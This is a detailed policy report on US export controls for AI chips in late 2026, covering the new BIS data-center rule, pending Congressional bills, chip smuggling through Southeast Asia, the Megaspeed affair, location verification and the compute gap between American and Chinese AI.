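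The new control attaches to the chips, and BIS's old opinions that computing services fall outside the rules still mostly stand. Summaries that say the rule turns renting out a chip into an export are therefore not quite right. But if an operator in Norway bought its chips for Norwegian customers and later starts renting them to Alibaba, that change of use is a transfer and needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. It also holds if the chips are part of a foreign-made server. Because the control depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States.

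Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license if the seller files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. But the American company still needs a license if it rents too much of that computing to a Chinese customer.

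**Foundries.** The rule leaves chip designers in countries that need a license with fewer ways to overcome the presumption of January 2025.

The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, the tiers and caps, several exceptions and the entry for model weights. It kept an exception for chips that companies send abroad for manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so an advanced chip made by TSMC is still subject to American rules wherever it is shipped.

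The table shows what a buyer with no Chinese owners or customers would have needed to buy H100s under each version. The version in the middle column never applied in practice, and it would have exempted small orders.

| Buyer | October 2023 rule | Diffusion Rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Nothing | An exception, without a cap | Nothing |
| Polish company in Poland | Nothing | License, within a national cap | Nothing |
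| Singaporean company in Singapore | Nothing | License, within a national cap | License |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Nothing | License, or standing approval with limits on its share abroad | Monthly reports by the seller |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | License, normally approved | License, within a national cap | License |

### How much computing is "significant"

The data-center control begins above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That is about 760 H100s of the version for large servers (about 15,800 TPP each), or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is about 990 of the slower plug-in H100 cards (12,104 TPP each), but only about 300 Blackwell chips (roughly 40,000 TPP each), or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, it will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve, as the MTOPS limits did.

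The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800 matches the H100 in TPP, so the same work on 760 chips would take about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model that was good two years ago, without anyone needing a license. The largest American training clusters are more than a hundred times that size.

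Operators could avoid a limit on single data centers by splitting a customer's work across several, so the rule counts "linked" data centers together. Linked sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of three sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 23.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license.

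Three unrelated operators renting out 500 chips each would not seem to be linked, however. That loophole is of little use for training, in which the chips must constantly exchange results, but quite useful for running finished models, because separate groups of chips can answer separate users. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may move training home and keep running models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be major subjects in the public comments.

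The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption helps companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, but the same chips can train a language model at other times, so the operator has to know what its customer is using them for. BIS drew a similar line for online merchants' encryption in 1998.

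### Deadlines and threats

Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Sellers can complete shipments that were already on their way if they arrive by December 21. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable, which is fair given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

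BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require licenses for more of their purchases, lower their standing in the export control system or put their companies on the Entity List. The Diffusion Rule had tried to limit diversion by capping what each country received. Its replacement leaves most countries uncapped but threatens penalties if they tolerate evasion.

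By early December, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Some of it will presumably go ahead if BIS grants licenses. BIS has not said how readily it will grant them, and "case by case" review could mean anything from routine approval to routine refusal.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has mostly opposed the White House's loosening of chip controls. Unlike the encryption bills of the 1990s, the chip bills of 2026 would tighten the rules and make it harder for the administration to loosen them again. As of December 5, 2026, none had become law, but three were close.

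The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills in April. In July Banks got one of them into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance than one on its own. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include three. The last approval they needed was that of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on December 3. Faisal describes the bills, and cites a Bloomberg report that the text of the whole package could appear within days:

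- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also has a section on remote access.
- **The Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department set rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips after export, by monitoring either their location or companies' inventories.
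- **The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies like ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

The 18-month ban would make the largest legal difference. Officials allowed H20 sales by giving an assurance and H200 sales by changing the review policy, but they could do neither for Blackwell chips while the ban was in force. The practical difference would be smaller for now, because the administration has not been licensing Blackwell sales to China.

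Nvidia's opposition has become less visible. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now said it supported the bill. Huang did not recall the comment Banks attributed to the company. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips for government audits, which is some of what the Chip Security Act would require. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, still opposed the measures in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), arguing that they would harm the American chip industry. Beijing had denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

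Senators from both parties were hostile at the hearing. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Scott, a Republican, said that if advanced chips were going there, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the committee, supports all three bills. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

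## How controlled chips and computing power reach Chinese companies

Smuggling, which Huang conceded at the Senate hearing, is one way around the chip controls. Chinese companies have also, mostly legally, bought chips before a ban took effect and rented chips in countries the rules did not cover. Huawei apparently got a Taiwanese factory to make its processors by ordering through another company.

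### Resale through third countries

In a typical smuggling case, a broker uses a company in a third country, often Singapore or Malaysia, to order servers as if for its own use, then sends them to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) identified this pattern largely from press investigations. In one case first reported by The Information, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a local company to place the order. The chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data center before going to China.

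Nvidia sells its chips mainly to companies like Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers that may then pass through distributors and resellers. Each seller knows its own customer and has little reason to ask who buys next. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules willfully. BIS can fine a company for a violation it did not know about, but reportedly seldom does. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies do best by knowing as little as the law allows. This is slightly overstated, because the regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, though officials have to prove the avoidance.

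Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS banned the A800 and H800. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that industry sources dated the big H100 operations to early 2024. By mid-2024, The Information had interviewed members of eight networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so dealers advertise them. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese websites, though some were probably fake.

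### Chips made for an undisclosed customer

TSMC made the processor that prompted the foundry rule. The research firm TechInsights found it inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in October 2024. TSMC had already stopped supplying a customer whose design matched the processor. Press reports named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

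Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that TSMC made 2 to 3 million pieces of this silicon. Each Huawei Ascend 910C processor uses two pieces, and about a quarter of the processors fail during packaging, so the supply would be enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million finished processors.

This kind of diversion is harder to spot than a suspicious server order because the factory ships correctly labeled chips to a customer it has worked with, and only the design reveals the real buyer. The foundry rule was meant to catch such orders, but McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who supports strict controls, writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the government did not fully enforce the rule before tightening it in November 2026.

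### Buying before a ban

Chinese companies have had good warning of most restrictions. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, for delivery in 2023 and 2024. Officials probably stopped much of the 2024 delivery by applying the October 2023 rule to Nvidia immediately. In early 2025, according to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months. Officials banned H20 sales that April, before Nvidia could deliver them all.

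Stockpiles of older chips make smuggling harder to measure. An A100 for sale in Shenzhen may have been smuggled through Malaysia last month or imported legally before October 2022. H100s are better evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia began selling them after the first controls and always needed a license to ship them to China.

### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad and use them over the network without anyone needing a license. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from one Chinese company had trained models on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia. If each server held eight H100s, the servers totaled about 38 million TPP, three times the level at which the November rule now requires a license.

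Renting computing power is less useful than owning chips. The operator can see roughly how much computing a customer uses, and can cut the customer off if the US government changes the rules. A government or military user would also hesitate to put secret work on a foreign company's machines. These drawbacks are small for a company training a commercial chatbot, and renting avoids the smuggler's markup and the risk of having no manufacturer support when a server fails.

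### Estimates of the number of chips

Estimates of smuggling often count chips in H100-equivalents, because one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips has the computing power of several older ones. The fullest estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It also compares its results with those of CNAS and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The ranges in the table are Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals.

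| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, CNAS | Smuggling in 2024 | 103,000 H100-equivalents (13,000 to 599,000) | Number of sellers times chips per seller, with a second estimate from known smuggling routes | Relies on a few press interviews with sellers |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggling in 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents (176,000 to 565,000) | Projects the CNAS figure forward | Any error in the CNAS figure carries over |
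| Epoch AI, reported cases | 2024 and 2025 | About 282,000 H100-equivalents | Adds up indictments and press investigations | Mostly unproven, and two cases dominate |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Scales up the reported cases and blends the result with an estimate of dealers' sales | Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light |
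| SemiAnalysis | Renting, as of early December 2026 | $12.58 billion in cloud business | Counts deals delayed or cancelled since the November rule | Measures dollars, not chips, and some deals may go ahead |

CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 chips before conversion. In October 2023, the same researchers' median forecast for chips smuggled in during 2024 was only 12,500.

Epoch AI's full estimate depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI first discounts the reported cases, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter. The figure of a quarter comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Epoch AI checks the result against an estimate of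 what dealers in China sell, and the medians are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. But both methods draw on some of the same press reports, and the dealer estimate takes its main assumptions from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the reported total. If the Megaspeed allegation were false, the total would fall by about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allows for this by using a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China.

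Legal sales look much larger in dollars than in computing power. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, but they provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. They were probably more useful for running finished models than that total implies. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is three times as large, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped a million H20s in 2024 alone, while Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling is 466,000 chips of all kinds.

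A single gap in TSMC's customer checks let through about as much silicon as dozens of brokers smuggled over years, and it may have mattered as much. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly four-fifths of the peak speed of an H100, so if Huawei could package and use all of that silicon, it would have the equivalent of 600,000 to 900,000 H100s. But Huawei also needs imported memory for each processor, and peak speed overstates how well its chips compare with Nvidia's because Nvidia's software is better.

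### Prosecutions

Most criminal cases have involved modest quantities. According to a plea deal, Hao Global, a Texas company, shipped 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. Other American cases involved about 1,600 H100s at ALX Solutions in California and 400 older A100s at Janford Realtor in Florida. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where $390 million of servers would go.

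The exception is the Supermicro case, in which the Justice Department in 2026 accused several people connected with the company, including an executive, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a firm that passed them on. Prosecutors said that this firm could not have stored or used so many servers, and that most went to China through brokers. They gave a specific figure for only part of the flow, $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. BIS had stopped shipments to the firm long before prosecutors made the case public, so there may be other cases the public does not know about.

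### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company, founded in 2023, that bought Nvidia chips to rent out. McGuire, drawing on The New York Times, reports that in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened the rules on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a new Singapore company. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then agreed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

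News coverage of the affair tends to merge two legal questions. If Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company, it could generally rent chips to Alibaba without a license at that time, but if it was a front for a Chinese owner, the sellers needed licenses for the chips even if all of them stayed in Malaysia.

Sending the chips on to China would have been illegal in either case. The main public evidence that this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Chips in storage or in transit could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export rules.

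*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Nvidia's defense that the government never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia the kind of letter it had used to restrict the A100 and the H20, and that Nvidia voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to the government's timeline, Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but American companies could sell chips to Aivres without a license because the rules do not restrict such sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

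Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours on December 1. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterward that Huang had previously denied that Nvidia chips had reached China but now agreed that some had. The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company.

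Two days later, at the Senate hearing, Huang said the reason was that Nvidia's inspectors had come to suspect Megaspeed was keeping them away from some of the boxes in its data centers (Mollman). Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public by saying there was no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed what he said. He acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, but said he had never given her confidential information. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after server makers had bought the chips, and said of the companies that rent from Nvidia's buyers that "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman).

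The Justice Department has backed Nvidia while pursuing people connected with Megaspeed. ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia and that the company had helped its export investigations. On December 8 the department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of diverting Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) called it the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed had facilitated smuggling. The two positions are compatible because a buyer could divert servers without Nvidia knowing. If the allegation is true, however, Huang's stated belief about Megaspeed was wrong.

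### What BIS can enforce

In 2024, BIS had $55 million to enforce controls on all dual-use exports. Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia hardware worth more than 80 times that amount. BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while the agency took on the chip controls and new sanctions on Russia. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom also covered Australia and its neighbors. In May 2024, BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limited what it could investigate inside China. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal 2026.

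Grunewald and Fist also estimate that smugglers can spend more than fifteen times as much on evasion as BIS can spend on enforcing the chip controls. This comparison is not very informative, since most police forces have less money than the criminals they pursue. BIS has an advantage over customs officers looking for drugs, because nearly all the smuggled chips come from Nvidia and a handful of companies build most of the servers. Grunewald and Fist recommend requiring exporters to notify BIS of each sale and resale, which would let a few analysts compare what a buyer ordered with the space and electricity it had.

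More money might not have changed the Megaspeed case much. Commerce investigators were asking about the company by May 2025, but eighteen months later it was still not on the Entity List. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. In December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every letter restricting a company's sales since January 2025. The list would show whether officials had put any warning in writing.

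### Location verification

Several proposals describe ways to check where a chip is after its sale. In the usual design, each chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip over fiber takes at least 45 milliseconds. A dishonest owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

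The method has limits. Parts of Vietnam are so close to China that response times could not reliably show which country a chip was in unless the server were very near it. Someone who extracted the chip's key could respond from anywhere. The main limit is that a smuggled chip can just not respond. Grunewald and Fist therefore want BIS to make regular proof of location a condition of import licenses, so that buyers whose chips stop responding risk losing future licenses. A front company that plans to buy only once would not care about its next license, but investigators would learn within weeks which chips had gone missing and who had sold them.

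The original Chip Security Act of 2025 would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days and made sellers report signs of diversion. The version now in the defense bill would also accept monitoring of companies' inventories. Neither approach would detect Chinese companies renting chips abroad, since a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba used all day would pass every location check. Inspectors in the 1990s had the same problem with exported supercomputers.

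Nvidia objected to hardware controls in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that building kill switches or back doors into chips would repeat the mistake of Clipper, the 1990s encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain. He argued that any such feature would give hackers a single point to attack and would destroy trust in American technology.

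The comparison works well for kill switches. A command that can shut down a customer's data center from abroad is dangerous if stolen, and hospitals and banks also rely on these chips. The commercial part of the argument also applies to location checks. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys Washington held, and a Saudi or Indian buyer may not want a chip that reports its location to Washington, particularly if Huawei offers one that doesn't.

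The comparison with Clipper mostly fails on privacy. Clipper let officials listen to calls, whereas a location check discloses only roughly where a chip is. The government would not need to store secret keys, because anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. But Clipper was voluntary, and buyers had other ways to encrypt their calls. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, so for now most of its customers would have to accept the check or settle for worse chips.

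Nvidia has since weakened its own objection. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from reply times. Nvidia now requires cloud customers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, tracking software based on this method. Customers install it as ordinary software, so the chip needs no hidden feature, but it can track smuggled chips only if the smuggler's front company installs it and leaves it running. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

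## What the chip controls have done to Chinese AI and to chip makers

Smuggling and rented data centers have eased but not ended China's chip shortage. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often talking about different effects. The controls can leave Chinese companies short of computing power without holding back their best models, and they can do either while giving Huawei a market that Nvidia used to dominate.

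### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that the American share was 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip is a little more than half as powerful as the world average.

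*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large computing clusters, gave China a larger share, 15 percent, and the United States about 75. The drop from 15 percent to the newer estimate of 10 doesn't show a decline, because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, while the newer estimate tries to count all the chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that cluster figures for China are lower bounds, since they include only systems that researchers could verify.

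A rough check supports the estimate that China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That puts the total near 20 million and a tenth of it near 2 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's computing power, which also implies about 2 million. Because both estimates come from Epoch AI, their agreement shows only that its numbers are consistent. Epoch AI also counts chips by owner rather than by user, so a server in Malaysia that Alibaba rents is counted under its owner.

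The contrast is larger between individual data centers. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could put enormous computing power into research while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Developers have an obvious reason to blame the chips when their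 models lag behind. That motive is a weaker explanation for Tencent's announcement to investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year, which its president attributed to the supply of AI chips.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the constraint on Chinese labs to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably own much less computing power than American ones. But the big Chinese companies could afford more chips than they were allowed to buy. Their rush orders of H20s in early 2025 were worth nearly as much as Alibaba's budget for a whole year.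 Capital is more likely to be the tighter limit for start-ups.

### How far behind are the models?

The answer ranges from almost level to eight months, depending on the method.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Testers estimate this lag by running American and Chinese models on the same benchmarks and finding when an American model first performed as well as the Chinese one does now.

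Most headlines use the difference in scores instead. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports a gap of about 3 percent in October. *US vs China*, an online dashboard that uses figures from Stanford University's AI Index, shows a gap of 2.7 points in March, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

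These figures are compatible with CAISI's. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on a test in January, 88 in May and 90 in September, when a Chinese model scores 88. The Chinese model is two points behind, or four months. As scores approach the maximum, the gap in points shrinks even if the lag in months stays the same. The lag is therefore the better measure, but it is imperfect because CAISI compares released models, and a company may hold its best one back.

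The size of the gap also depends on the task being tested. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Some analysts thought it could narrow the gap within weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). A few days later, British and American government testers reported that it scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack tasks, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Both governments have an interest in that result, but a 44-point difference is too large to be explained by presentation. Popular rankings evidently miss some abilities that the controls were meant to limit.

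### Why a large shortage produces a small lag

The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010. The United States has acquired about 7.2 times as much as China since 2022. If the developers' training runs differed by the same ratio and nothing else mattered, China should be behind by the time it takes that growth to cover a factor of 7.2:

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 1.4 years

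That is about 17 months, twice CAISI's estimate.

Part of the explanation is that America's computing power is divided among several developers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written when China's share of the world's advanced computing power looked like 15 percent, put Google's share at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. It predicted that a fivefold American lead would keep China only three to six months behind, because China could concentrate its chips in one project. There is little sign that China has done so, but national totals are still a poor guide to the lag because they don't show the size of any one training run.

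Better algorithms explain some of the rest. Chatham House argues that a policy built around hardware is out of date, since DeepSeek got strong results from efficient memory management and synthetic training data, though it concedes that the controls limit Chinese computing power. But a method that gets twice as much out of each chip also helps a developer with seven times as many chips once that developer learns of it, and Chinese labs publish many of their methods. Efficiency can therefore shorten China's lag, but it is a poor reason to expect China to pull ahead.

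The main complication is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't tell how much the exchanges improved any model. If distillation matters a lot, the eight-month lag partly reflects how long copying takes, and it would grow if American companies managed to stop the copying. In that case, a short lag wouldn't prove that Chinese developers no longer need the chips.

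### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

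Epoch AI calculated the total from the amount of memory Huawei could get. AI processors normally need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type that BIS restricted in December 2024 and that China has barely begun to make.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower, cheaper kind, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stacks, stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025 |
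| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the year's output depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That estimate is best read as a low case because it leaves out processors with slower memory, which are half of Huawei's units this year.

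Market reports are consistent with a shortage. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei ships its own stacks without naming the manufacturer. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, put the quoted price of an Ascend 950DT card above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 percent in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT matches Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. At the higher price, it delivers about half as much per dollar as the B300.

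The memory shortage should ease. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Chinese memory maker CXMT may go from using 5,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that the controls will stop holding back China's memory industry in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI also expects the memory gap to shrink, from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it expects China's processors to become the main problem as Nvidia's improve faster.

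### Chips without the best machines

Chinese processors lag mainly because of lithography, the printing of circuits with light. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print very fine lines in one pass. Chinese chip makers use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which need several passes for the same layer, and each pass takes time and can spoil the chip. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines from China since 2019, three years before the AI chip rules.

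SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made more progress without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines than many people expected. Its best process in mass production puts 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030. It also thinks China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

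The EUV ban has probably done more lasting damage than any limit on finished chips. Buyers could smuggle, rent or stockpile H100s, but EUV machines are made only by ASML, are the size of a bus and need constant servicing. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would also ban exports to China of all ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, the best China can still buy (McGuire).

Huawei has responded by linking many weaker processors into one system, much like the computer clusters of the 1990s. It links 384 where Nvidia links 72, and it planned to ship systems of 8,192 by the end of 2026. Processors at opposite ends of such a large system communicate over slower, more crowded connections, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps related work close together. Software is Huawei's weakest area. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, Huawei sent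 engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. As Huawei gains Chinese customers, they will report more bugs, which should help it improve the software.

### Beijing's restrictions on American chips

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese market, and US policy caused only part of the loss. IDC, a market research company, counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year before. That was 34 percent of the market, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report by the investment firm AdValorem. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips have since overtaken Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), but he was relying on Huawei's own data.

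Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers together passed half of the market in 2026, though Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Market shares by unit also overstate the Chinese companies' position, since many of their chips are slower and do simpler work.

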